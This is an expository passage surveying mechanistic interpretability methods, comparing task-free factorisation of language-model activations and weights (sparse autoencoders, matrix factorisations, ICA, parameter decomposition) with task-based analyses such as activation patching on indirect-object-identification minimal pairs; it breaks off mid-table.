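# Factorising a whole model without a task, compared with analysing one task at a time

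## Two ways to take a model apart, and what it means to control a variable

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers break a trained network into pieces that a person can examine, and they do this in two ways. Some factorise the model with no particular behaviour in mind. They search for simpler parts that add up to its weights, or to the internal values they record while it processes a large and varied body of text. Others start from one task, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. They write inputs that differ in a single respect and trace which pieces of the model carry that difference to the output.

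### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture of current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Training sets the model's weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes anew for each input.

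At each token position the model carries forward a vector, a list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block and then an MLP block, and each block adds its output to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream h after layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling step, as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

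where h′_ℓ is the stream just after the attention block has added its part. At any depth, then, the stream is the sum of the input and everything that earlier blocks have added, and researchers can study those contributions separately.

Attention blocks move information between positions. Each block has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head compares a "query" vector at one position with "key" vectors at the positions available to it and turns the matches into proportions. It then mixes "value" vectors in those proportions and adds the result to the stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

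An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one weight matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the neurons, and they usually far outnumber the stream's dimensions.

### Superposition, and why single neurons are poor units

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. No single description fits such a neuron, which makes neurons difficult to use as the unit of study, although they look like the obvious choice. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A feature here is roughly a direction in activation space whose strength tracks some concept.

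Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a very small case. Two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, and the layer stores both in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means f₁ is on, and a negative h means f₂ is on. The readout fails only when both are on, because h is then 0 and both look absent. This happens with probability p², so the share of each feature's variance that is lost is p²/(p(1 − p)) = p/(1 − p), or about 1% when p is 0.01. The readout has to be nonlinear, because the best linear one recovers half of the variance, however rare the features are.

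Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If two features lie at right angles, each on its own neuron, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, and no information is lost. Barez and colleagues therefore class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Whether or not superposition is the cause, studying a polysemantic neuron does not isolate a single feature.

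Larger ready-made units have a similar problem. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that neurons, heads and whole layers do not always correspond to single interpretable computations. In the small language model they took apart, the components they found in attention layers typically span several heads.

### Factorisation

If the ready-made parts are poor units, one can try to compute better ones. Run the model on n inputs, record the d activations at one place in the model each time, and stack the records as the rows of a matrix X. A factorisation writes

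X ≈ CD

where D, the dictionary, has k rows, each of them a direction in the same d-dimensional space, and C holds the coefficients: one row per input, with the amount of each direction in that input's activation.

Good reconstruction cannot pick out one answer. For any invertible k × k matrix A, the pair CA and A⁻¹D has exactly the same product as C and D. The researcher has to add a further requirement, and *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) goes as far as to state that the proposed unsupervised methods "only differ in their constraints". *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) sets several of them side by side:

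- K-means clustering allows each input a single direction, with coefficient 1.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be at right angles to one another.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) rules out negative numbers in both C and D.
- Archetypal analysis makes each input's coefficients proportions that sum to 1, and each direction a weighted average of real activations.
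- Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to reconstruct activations from a wide layer, let only a few coefficients differ from zero on any one input.

The requirement affects how sparse the descriptions are. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) reports that K-means gives extremely sparse descriptions, PCA gives dense ones and NMF falls between them. It also rates NMF's concepts as particularly interpretable, although PCA reconstructs the activations better. PCA can return at most d directions, which is too few if the layer holds more than d features.

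SAEs fit the superposition hypothesis more closely, since they allow more directions than dimensions and assume that few are active at a time. Suppose that a dictionary in two dimensions contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (1, 1) can be written as the sum of the first two or as the third alone, and a preference for sparsity selects the third. This does not show whether the model itself represents one concept or two. Sparsity also does not always leave only one candidate. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) notes that two different sparse combinations can produce the same activation unless the dictionary meets a further condition.

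Researchers also factorise weights. The parts, or parameter components, are then vectors in weight space that add up to the weights of the model.

### A task and a minimal pair

A task, in the other approach, is a behaviour that the researcher chooses and represents by a dataset of inputs with correct outputs. One of the most studied is indirect object identification, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced for GPT-2 small. The version of the prompt in a later benchmark, by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, reads:

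*When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to*

The right continuation is "Mary". The simple rule is to choose whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) explains that the task suits experiments because the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and because experimenters can vary the names, places, objects and sentence pattern independently.

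The score depends on what counts as success. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name on 99.3% of their prompts, but gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%. On Mueller and colleagues' prompts, the model's accuracy was 92% when the correct name had to be its top choice among all tokens, and 100% when the correct name only had to beat the other listed names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7%.

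Now change one word: *When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to*. The right answer is now "John". The two prompts form a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the controlled variable, which in this case is which name the sentence repeats. A controlled variable is a property of the input that the researcher changes on purpose while holding the rest fixed. (School science lessons often use the phrase the other way round, for whatever the experimenter holds constant.)

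Choosing the pair takes some care, because one changed word can alter several properties of the sentence together. In the original prompt the indirect object is "Mary" and comes first of the two names. In the changed prompt it is "John" and comes second, so both its identity and its position have moved. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, go through a set of such changes and the property that each one traces. Applied to the running example, they look like this:

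| Changed prompt | Right answer | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, **Mary** gave an apple to | John | Identity and position of the indirect object |
| When **John and Mary** went to the store, John gave an apple to | Mary | Position of the indirect object, but not its identity |
| When **John and Mary** went to the store, **Mary** gave an apple to | John | Identity of the indirect object, but not its position |
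| When Mary and John went to the store, **Bob** gave an apple to | None | Whether any name is repeated |

Mueller and colleagues hold that the second input of a pair largely defines the task. If that input replaces a name with a random one, the experiment measures how the model prefers the indirect object to a random name, which is different from how it produces the indirect object.

### Two kinds of control

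One kind of control is changing one thing in the input. Another is intervention, which means setting an internal quantity of the model to a chosen value and observing the effect on the output. A method can have either without the other, though discussions of "controlled" experiments on models often don't distinguish the two.

| | No intervention inside the model | Intervention inside the model |
|---|---|---|
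| **No chosen input variable** | SAE training on activations from general text | Ablation-based weight decomposition on general text |
| **Chosen input variable** | Probing on labelled inputs | Activation patching on minimal pairs |

In SAE training, the researcher makes choices such as the text, the layer, the dictionary size and the strength of the sparsity requirement, but none of them isolates a property of the input. The researcher also collects the activations without changing how the model runs.

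Ablation-based weight decomposition constantly intervenes on the model by ablating components, which means removing their contributions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) calls a piece of the weights causally unimportant on an input to the extent that one can ablate it without changing the output. Bushnaq and colleagues build on that definition and train a decomposition on general text, without writing pairs of sentences that differ in a chosen respect. Their experiment can therefore show that a component matters on a given sentence, but researchers still have to work out which property of the sentence makes it matter.

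In probing, a researcher might label thousands of prompts by which name they repeat, then train a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations at some layer. Success means that the information is present and accessible at that layer, but not necessarily that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues report that even networks with random weights make broad families of input properties linearly readable, which is a good reason for caution. Control over the input is also only as good as the labels. If John was the repeated name mostly in sentences about shops, a probe could succeed by detecting shops.

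Activation patching on minimal pairs combines both controls. The researcher runs the model on the prompt that repeats "Mary", saves one activation, and copies it into a run on the prompt that repeats "John". If the prediction moves from "Mary" towards "John", that activation carries some of the difference between the two prompts.

The combination is more selective than intervention alone. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and the model's activations encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence is about a location. An ablation can disturb the output through any of these. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of statement the same. It therefore can't detect components that behave the same way in both runs, such as one that represents "the answer is a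 place", even if they are necessary for the output.

### What "whole-model" can mean

Researchers who factorise without a task often describe the result as an account of the whole model. That can mean at least three things.

Factorising a "whole" model may mean covering all inputs at one layer. An SAE trained on general text covers whatever kinds of input the text contains, but, as Shi and colleagues stress, a dictionary fitted at one site measures only the representation available there. "Whole" may also mean all layers, with a dictionary for each or one that spans several. The researcher must then also explain how the parts at one layer give rise to those at the next. Or it may mean all the weights, which Bushnaq and colleagues aim to factorise in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their components must sum to the model's weights, but a sample of text still determines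 where one component ends and another begins.

An analysis can be broad in one of these senses and narrow in another. Wang and colleagues traced the indirect object task from the output far back through the layers of GPT-2 small, but they intervened only on attention heads and drew their sentences from 15 templates.

The two approaches differ on three questions. The first is whether the parts that a factorisation finds with nothing controlled are the only ones that satisfy its requirements, or one of many sets that fit equally well. The second is whether the model uses those parts to compute its output or they merely describe its activations. The third is whether researchers can learn anything about the rest of the model from a circuit, the subset of components and connections that they hold responsible for behaviour on a task.

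## The case for factorising activations without a task

The main argument for working without a task is that nobody has a list of what a language model represents. A researcher can write a minimal pair only for a property they have already thought of. Prompts that repeat "Mary" or "John" can show how GPT-2 small handles repeated names, but they can't reveal a property the researcher never thought to vary.

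In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer. They found three latents, the units of a learned dictionary, that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of characters. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The researchers understood the third only after they decoded the strings it responded to, which stood for ordinary readable text. It is hard to imagine anyone designing a task around that distinction beforehand.

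A related argument is that a task imposes the researcher's own categories. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, object that supervised methods for finding subspaces (parts of activation space with one or more dimensions) start from a human account of the computation, "thus requiring anticipating possible mechanisms". If the model divides the problem up differently, such an experiment measures how well the researcher's variable fits and may miss the variable the model uses. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, aim instead to find interpretable directions "without any prior about the concepts they represent".

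Factorising without a task is also practical, because one dictionary can serve many later questions, including ones that nobody had in mind when fitting it. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope are public collections of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models, and the website Neuronpedia publishes descriptions of their latents. Someone with a new question can start by looking up which latents respond to the relevant text. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accordingly make decomposition the first step in reverse engineering a network, followed by describing the parts and checking the descriptions.

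A dictionary still depends on the text it was learned from, because a property that never varies in that text cannot get its own direction. It also depends on the requirement the researcher adds to X ≈ CD, and the methods below differ mainly in that requirement.

### Few directions at a time: sparse autoencoders

An SAE assumes that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Let x be one row of X, the activation on one input. The SAE computes

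c = ReLU((x − b)E + e)

x̂ = cD + b

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a matrix E, adds an offset e, and replaces negative results with zero (the function called ReLU). The result c holds one coefficient per latent. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the rows of the dictionary D in those amounts, plus a constant b, to give the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts E, D, e and b to minimise

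‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ cᵢ

averaged over the training activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a charge for using latents, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. Researchers usually fix the length of each row of D, since the network could otherwise avoid the charge by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the rows.

The sparsity penalty shrinks every coefficient, including those that ought to be large. The TopK variant, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) applied to large language models in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, removes the penalty and instead keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients on each input, setting the rest to zero. This lets the researcher choose the number of active latents directly, but a simple input gets as many as a complicated one.

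*Towards Monosemanticity* focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for an MLP block with 512 neurons. One latent responded to Arabic script. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to the residual stream of other small models.

Once trained, the encoder computes coefficients for any new text in a single step that takes little compute, which makes a public dictionary useful to others. Training a good dictionary takes some tuning. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 small SAEs and found that weak sparsity settings left latents active on far too many inputs, while strong ones produced many "dead" latents that never became active. SAEs trained on the same data can also learn different latents.

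### Groups of neurons: semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation

The directions in an SAE's dictionary need not correspond to any particular neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva wanted factors that a person could trace back to parts of the model, so they factorised the neuron activations inside one MLP block and required every factor to be a small group of neurons.

Their method, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, minimises the squared error ‖X − CD‖² with two restrictions. No coefficient in C may be negative, and each row of D may use only about 1% of the neurons (5% in GPT-2, which has fewer). The entries of D can have either sign, because neurons in current models take negative as well as positive values. That is the reason for the "semi". The computer repeats three steps:

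1. Hold C fixed and solve for D by least squares: D ← (CᵀC + λI)⁻¹CᵀX, where a small λ keeps the calculation stable.
2. Hold D fixed and multiply each entry of C by a non-negative number that reduces the error. An entry that starts at or above zero can therefore never fall below it.
3. In each row of D, keep the largest entries by size and set the rest to zero.

Because the coefficients cannot be negative, the factorisation can add factors but not subtract them, which favours factors that each account for a recognisable part of the activation. The matrix C also gives each factor's contribution on every token of the training text, so a researcher can label a factor by reading the tokens with the largest entries. In Llama-3.1-8B, one factor had its largest entries on "resonates", "resonating" and "resonate".

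Shafran and colleagues used only 200 sentences of training text. They drew 20 concepts from Neuronpedia and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. They set the number of factors between 100 and 400. The factorisation used no labels, but the researchers had chosen most of the topics it could find.

They used steering to test whether the factors influence the model, adding a factor to the activations while the model writes and checking whether the text moves towards the factor's label. The model continued the prompt "I think that" eight times at each of seven strengths, with both signs of each factor. GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept, and only the result from each factor's best setting was kept. With 100 factors per layer in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the factors beat SAEs at every layer tested, and they often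 matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept.

The absolute scores were low. In Llama-3.1-8B the combined score (the harmonic mean of the concept and fluency scores) averaged 0.10 at the first layer and peaked at 0.45 at layer 23. The comparison with SAEs is also not fully direct. The SAEs trained on the same 200 sentences had only 100 latents and far less data than SAEs usually get, and the public SAEs covered MLP outputs, not neurons. In the later layers, the labels for all methods came from the words that each direction makes more or less likely, so the steering test partly checks whether a direction produces the words used to label it.

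The clearest evidence that these neuron groups have specific effects comes from a smaller experiment on days of the week. The researchers generated about 200 sentences on days, months and other units of time, factorised the activations, and compared the factors for Monday to Sunday. The seven factors shared a core of neurons, and each had its own neurons as well. Amplifying the core in GPT-2 Large raised the logits of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying only Sunday's own neurons raised the logit of "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered those of the other days by 0.4 to 2.0. The separation was not always this clear. Amplifying Tuesday's own neurons raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5, although it lowered the other days by at least 2.2.

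One can also factorise D itself, so that a few broad factors combine many narrow ones. To test whether this hierarchy is reflected in the model's behaviour, the researchers compared the words that broad and narrow factors promote. In Llama-3.1-8B, broad factors also promoted 46% of the words that their narrow factors promoted most, compared with 5% for randomly paired factors.

### Regions with their own directions: mixtures of factor analysers

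A dictionary of separate directions is poorly suited to a concept with several dimensions. Earlier research found that GPT-2 represents the days of the week roughly in a circle. An SAE can cover the circle with several latents, but its dictionary doesn't show that they belong together.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, assume instead that activations gather in regions and that within a region they vary in only a few directions. Their model is a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical method from the 1990s. An activation in region k has the form

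x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are the directions in which activations there vary, and z says how far this activation has moved along each of them. If z and the noise follow bell curves, each region is a stretched cloud with covariance WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is the variance of the noise in each dimension. Training chooses the centres, directions, noise and region weights πₖ that make the recorded activations most probable. That is, it minimises the average over the data of

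−log Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)

where N is the density of a bell-shaped cloud.

The result still fits X ≈ CD. The dictionary contains every centre and every local direction, so 8,000 regions with one centre and ten directions each give 88,000 rows. An activation mostly uses the rows of a single region, adding some amount of each local direction to the centre. Only the subspace spanned by a region's ten directions is determined, not the individual directions, because rotating them among themselves leaves the cloud unchanged.

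Shafran and colleagues fitted mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from The Pile, a large and varied collection of text, at two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. One region in Llama covers kinds of fiction. Moving an activation towards its centre promotes words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". One local direction in the region promotes "fantasy", "tale" and "RPG", and another promotes "television" and "series". Other regions are much narrower, such as one for the word "National". Several regions often share a broad topic. Of 670 regions examined, 61% had at least one region on the same theme among their three nearest neighbours.

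By the researchers' measure, interpretable parts made up 96% of the size of a decomposition with factor analysers and 29% with SAEs. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the two methods were judged by different tests. For SAEs, a language model judged whether the published description of each active latent fitted the context. For the local part of a factor analyser's region, students judged whether an activation resembled its nearest neighbours more than the farthest points in the same region.

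The steering test was similar to the one for neuron groups, with 250 randomly chosen centres or latents per layer. The researchers moved each activation part of the way to a centre. On Gemma, the median score was roughly double that of SAEs. On Llama it was about a third higher, with layer 8 as an exception that lowered the average. The factor analysers' outputs were somewhat less fluent, scoring about 0.85 to 0.90 at Gemma's later layer, compared with 1.00 for SAEs. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any unsupervised method.

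They also ran a localisation test from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. It asks whether researchers can find the part of an activation that holds one property, such as a city's continent, and change the model's answer by replacing that part alone. These are the accuracies in per cent, with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the relevant subspace from labelled examples, for comparison:

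| Model and property | PCA | SAE | Factor analysers | DAS (supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, position of the right answer | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
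| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, position of the right answer | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The factor analysers beat SAEs in every row, but this is weak evidence for a dictionary built without a task. For this test the researchers fitted new mixtures, with 25 to 250 regions, to the benchmark's own training examples instead of using the ones fitted to The Pile. They then learned from labelled examples which rows of the dictionary to replace. A single factor analyser, without regions, did as well as the mixture on continent, language and country. Regions helped only with the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, where the single analyser reached 35.0% on Gemma and the mixture 80.2%.

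### Independent sources: functional networks from ICA

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method from signal processing that neuroscientists use on brain scans. A scanner records the combined effect of many processes at each point in the brain. ICA estimates the separate processes by assuming that they are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the value of another. Neuroscientists call the brain regions whose activity rises and falls with one process a functional network.

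Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, treated a language model's activations like a brain scan, with tokens in place of moments in time. Their "neurons" are the outputs of each MLP block, not the hidden neurons inside it. GPT-2 small has 768 of these outputs per block, or 9,216 in total.

The algorithm first centres the data and rescales it so that all directions are uncorrelated and have the same variance. It then looks for directions along which the data's distribution differs most from a bell curve. A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so a direction with a very different distribution is more likely to reflect a single source. In X ≈ CD, the columns of C are the sources, and each row of D shows how strongly every neuron takes part in one network. A threshold reduces that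 row to a short list of neurons.

Liu and colleagues extracted ten template networks from pooled samples of news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. They then ran ICA on further single samples and counted how often the same networks came back, treating an overlap of more than 0.2 as a match (the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either network). Their counts add up to 2,716 matches in GPT-2 but only 19 in ChatGLM3-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters. They suggest, but did not test, that larger models divide their functions more finely, so that ten networks are too few.

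To find out whether the networks matter, they masked (ablated) their neurons in a copy of GPT-2 trained to sort news articles by topic:

| Neurons masked in GPT-2 | Accuracy on news topics |
|---|---|
| None | 86.1% |
| A random 15% | 84.9% |
| Network 1 (37 neurons) | 85.4% |
| Network 5 (36 neurons) | 57.5% |
| All ten networks (under 2%) | 55.6% |

Masking 36 neurons did far more harm than masking well over a thousand random ones. ICA produced both network 1 and network 5, yet masking network 1 lowered performance by less than one percentage point, so a network's independence evidently does not guarantee its importance.

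The harm was not specific to one skill either. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, masking ten networks reduced the score to exactly zero on five of seven datasets. Guessing would score higher, so the model must have stopped giving usable answers. ChatGLM3-6B could still summarise an article with a random 15% of its neurons masked, but when one network was masked, its whole summary was "The international". Some of the listed neurons are clearly vital, but the only comparison was with random masking, which cannot show that their importance comes from forming a network. The comparison would give the same result if the lists merely included a few neurons with exceptionally large outputs that the rest of the model depends on.

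The researchers also did the reverse and masked everything outside the networks. GPT-2 still reached 68.5% on the news task with 86 neurons from ten networks. It matched the intact model with 1,606 neurons, about a sixth of the total, from a decomposition into 512 networks. Unlike the factors for weekdays or kinds of fiction, none of these networks has a description of what it represents.

The same group has used ICA to shrink language models. In *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) worked layer by layer, extracted 128 networks from each batch of 40 text samples, and removed the neurons that appeared in none of these networks. Their version of ICA requires the rows of D to be independent, rather than the columns of C.

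They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Using the networks to prune 20% of Vicuna-7B raised its perplexity from 11.3 to 16.4, compared with 16.7 for FLAP, a method that scores neurons individually. When the same correction was added to both methods, perplexity was 15.8 and 16.3 respectively. These small improvements are modest support for the idea that groups matter beyond their individual neurons.

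In *FNF* (2026), Liu, Ning and colleagues used networks to detect whether one model derives from another. They fed both models the same text, extracted 64 networks from each, and compared how the networks' activity rose and fell. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the best match among the 4,096 possible pairs of networks had a rank correlation of 0.95. Because this is only the best match, it does not show that the two models agree in general.

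The researchers used the same method in all three projects but fitted new networks each time instead of reusing a dictionary. They fitted them first to the outputs of MLP blocks, then to values inside those blocks, and then to the outputs of whole layers. The public SAE collections provide more evidence than these projects that one dictionary will serve many questions.

### Independent subspaces: minimising the distance to neighbours

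Huang and Hahn also look for independence, but between subspaces instead of single directions. They start from the idea that many features are mutually exclusive. If the subject of a sentence is "Alice", it cannot also be "Bob". Superposition causes little interference between such features, because they never occur together. Features that do occur together, such as the subject and the previous token, would interfere if they overlapped, so training should favour keeping them at right angles. If this holds, each set of mutually exclusive features has its own subspace, which works like a variable that takes one value at a time.

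The method rotates the activation space with an orthogonal matrix R and cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks, one per subspace. For each activation and each block, it finds the nearest other activation, looking only at the coordinates in that block. It then adjusts R to minimise

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ dist(ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾, nearest neighbour of ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾)

where ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of the n-th rotated activation in block s. Suppose that one block holds exactly one variable with three possible values. The activations then lie along three lines in that block, and each has close neighbours. If the block mixes parts of two variables, the activations spread over all the combinations and the neighbours are farther away.

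The method can also be justified without assuming that features exclude one another exactly. The dependence between subspaces, or total correlation, equals the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole space. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole space, so lowering the separate entropies lowers the dependence. The method does this by reducing distances to neighbours within each subspace, since small distances roughly indicate low entropy. It sets the sizes of the subspaces during training by starting with many small ones and merging any two that still share too much information.

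Huang and Hahn first tried this on an artificial network that stores 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features form two groups of 20, with at most one feature in each group active at a time. In the trained network, the two groups lay in subspaces at right angles to each other, and the method recovered these subspaces almost perfectly from the activations alone.

For GPT-2 small, they relied on earlier circuit research, mostly on the indirect object task, that had worked out what information certain activations carry. In five tests, they changed one piece of information in the input and patched each subspace in turn. If the subspaces match the model's variables, nearly all of the effect should come from one subspace. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have an equal effect and close to 1 when one dominates. The average over all tests was 0.71 for their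 subspaces, 0.56 for the best alternative, 0.38 for the better of two versions of PCA and 0.21 for a random rotation. Before adjusting for the size of the subspaces, though, the best alternative gave the more concentrated effect on two of the five tests.

They also report that, in models with about 2 billion parameters, the method found one subspace for information the model takes from the prompt and a separate one for knowledge it acquired in training.

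### What reconstruction error leaves out

Most of these methods try to keep CD close to X, and X − CD is what the dictionary fails to describe. This error is often summarised as the share of variance left unexplained. That share can be tiny even when the dictionary misses something important, because a rare feature can add little variance. For example, a feature might be present on one input in a thousand with strength 3, in a layer whose total variance is 100. It contributes 0.001 × 0.999 × 9, or about 0.009, to that total. A dictionary without this feature can still explain 99.99% of the variance, even if the feature decides the model's answer whenever it is present.

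Researchers can partly check for this by replacing the original activation with its reconstruction and measuring how much the model's output changes. Shafran and colleagues used such a check to choose among their small SAEs. The check has the same weakness for rare features if its results are only averaged over ordinary text. A high error on a single input can also be a sign that the description of that input is unreliable, for example when a mixture of factor analysers assigns unfamiliar input to a region even though none fits.

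A low reconstruction error does not make the factors meaningful. K-means with one centre for every training input would reconstruct the training data perfectly and give no insight into them. Huang and Hahn's method shows this even more clearly, because C = XRᵀ and D = R, so CD = XRᵀR = X for any rotation R. A random rotation therefore reconstructs the activations as perfectly as the trained one. In the tests on GPT-2, the random rotation scored 0.21 and the trained one scored 0.71, a difference due entirely to the assumption about neighbours.

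The results in *From Directions to Regions* also suggest that lower reconstruction error does not ensure better steering. The paper's text states that SAEs always have the lower error, but its table shows this at only two of the four layers. At layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B, the error was at most 0.005 for the factor analysers and 0.023 for the SAE, yet the factor analysers' weak steering at this layer lowered their overall results. At layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, the SAE had the lower error, 0.592 against 0.800 for the largest mixture, but the centres of the regions steered about twice as well as the SAE's latents on that model.

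## The case for factorising the weights of the whole model

Activations are the results of a computation that the model's weights carry out. A dictionary of activations can show which directions are present at two neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, but not how the weights between the layers turn one set into the other. Some researchers therefore argue for factorising the weights instead.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, use the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The network may store this fact in neurons scattered over several layers, so a dictionary for any one layer would miss part of it. All the network's weights together form a single list of numbers, a vector in "parameter space", and this is what training adjusts. Braun and colleagues contend that one vector in this space implements the fact. Changing the weights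 along that vector changes the output when an input calls for the fact, and removing it has no effect on other inputs. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the same reason more briefly, arguing that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, it is natural to look for them there.

Bushnaq and colleagues add a practical complaint about transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input. A transcoder is usually much wider than the block it replaces and may use different nonlinear functions, so it can compute things that the block could not. Even when its outputs match the block's, it is hard to tell from the transcoder which of the model's own weights to edit or how the model will behave on unfamiliar text.

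A neuron-by-neuron account describes the weights exactly, but it is needlessly long and its neurons are polysemantic. Braun and colleagues want components that sum to the original weights and are each as simple as possible. They also want the model to need only a few of these components on any one input.

### From attributions to ablations

Attribution-based parameter decomposition gives every component as many parameters as the whole network. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output (its attribution). It adds up the k components with the highest estimates and trains this partial network to give the same output as the original. Other loss terms make the components sum to the original weights and penalise those that span many layers or directions. Its developers tried the method only on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew.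 In a network that stores more features than it has dimensions, they recovered one component per feature.

The method is impractical for larger models. A hundred components need a hundred times the network's memory, and k must be close to the right value, which nobody knows for a real model. Gradient estimates of importance are often poor. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* addresses these problems by splitting each weight matrix separately into very simple pieces and testing their importance by ablation. Small networks predict how far each piece can be ablated on a given input, and ablating pieces by random amounts during training tests these predictions. This approach recovered the known mechanisms in the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones.

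Random checks were too weak for language models. Bushnaq and colleagues found that an optimiser could still pick out combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose ablation badly damaged the output. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), published in April 2026, builds this search into training.

### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of subcomponents and a remainder:

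W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each term u_c v_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of nonzero matrix. Multiplying it by an input x gives (v_c · x) u_c, which is u_c scaled by how far x extends along v_c. For example, with v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 2), the input (3, 5) gives 3 × (0, 2) = (0, 6). *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a later paper in the same line, therefore treats a subcomponent as a mechanism that reads one direction and writes another. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and VPD treats Δ as never needed.

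A separate network then predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at every token. A value of 1 means that ablating the subcomponent would change the model's output, and 0 means that ablating it wholly or partly would not. Going by the sizes that Bushnaq and colleagues list, this network has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model they factorised. It also uses the whole passage, including later tokens, whereas the model uses only the current and earlier tokens at each position.

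To test the predictions, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays in place. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. VPD runs the model with the masked weights and measures how far its predictions move from the original ones. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. VPD chooses some values of r at random and others by gradient ascent, which adjusts them step by step to do as much damage as possible.

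Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
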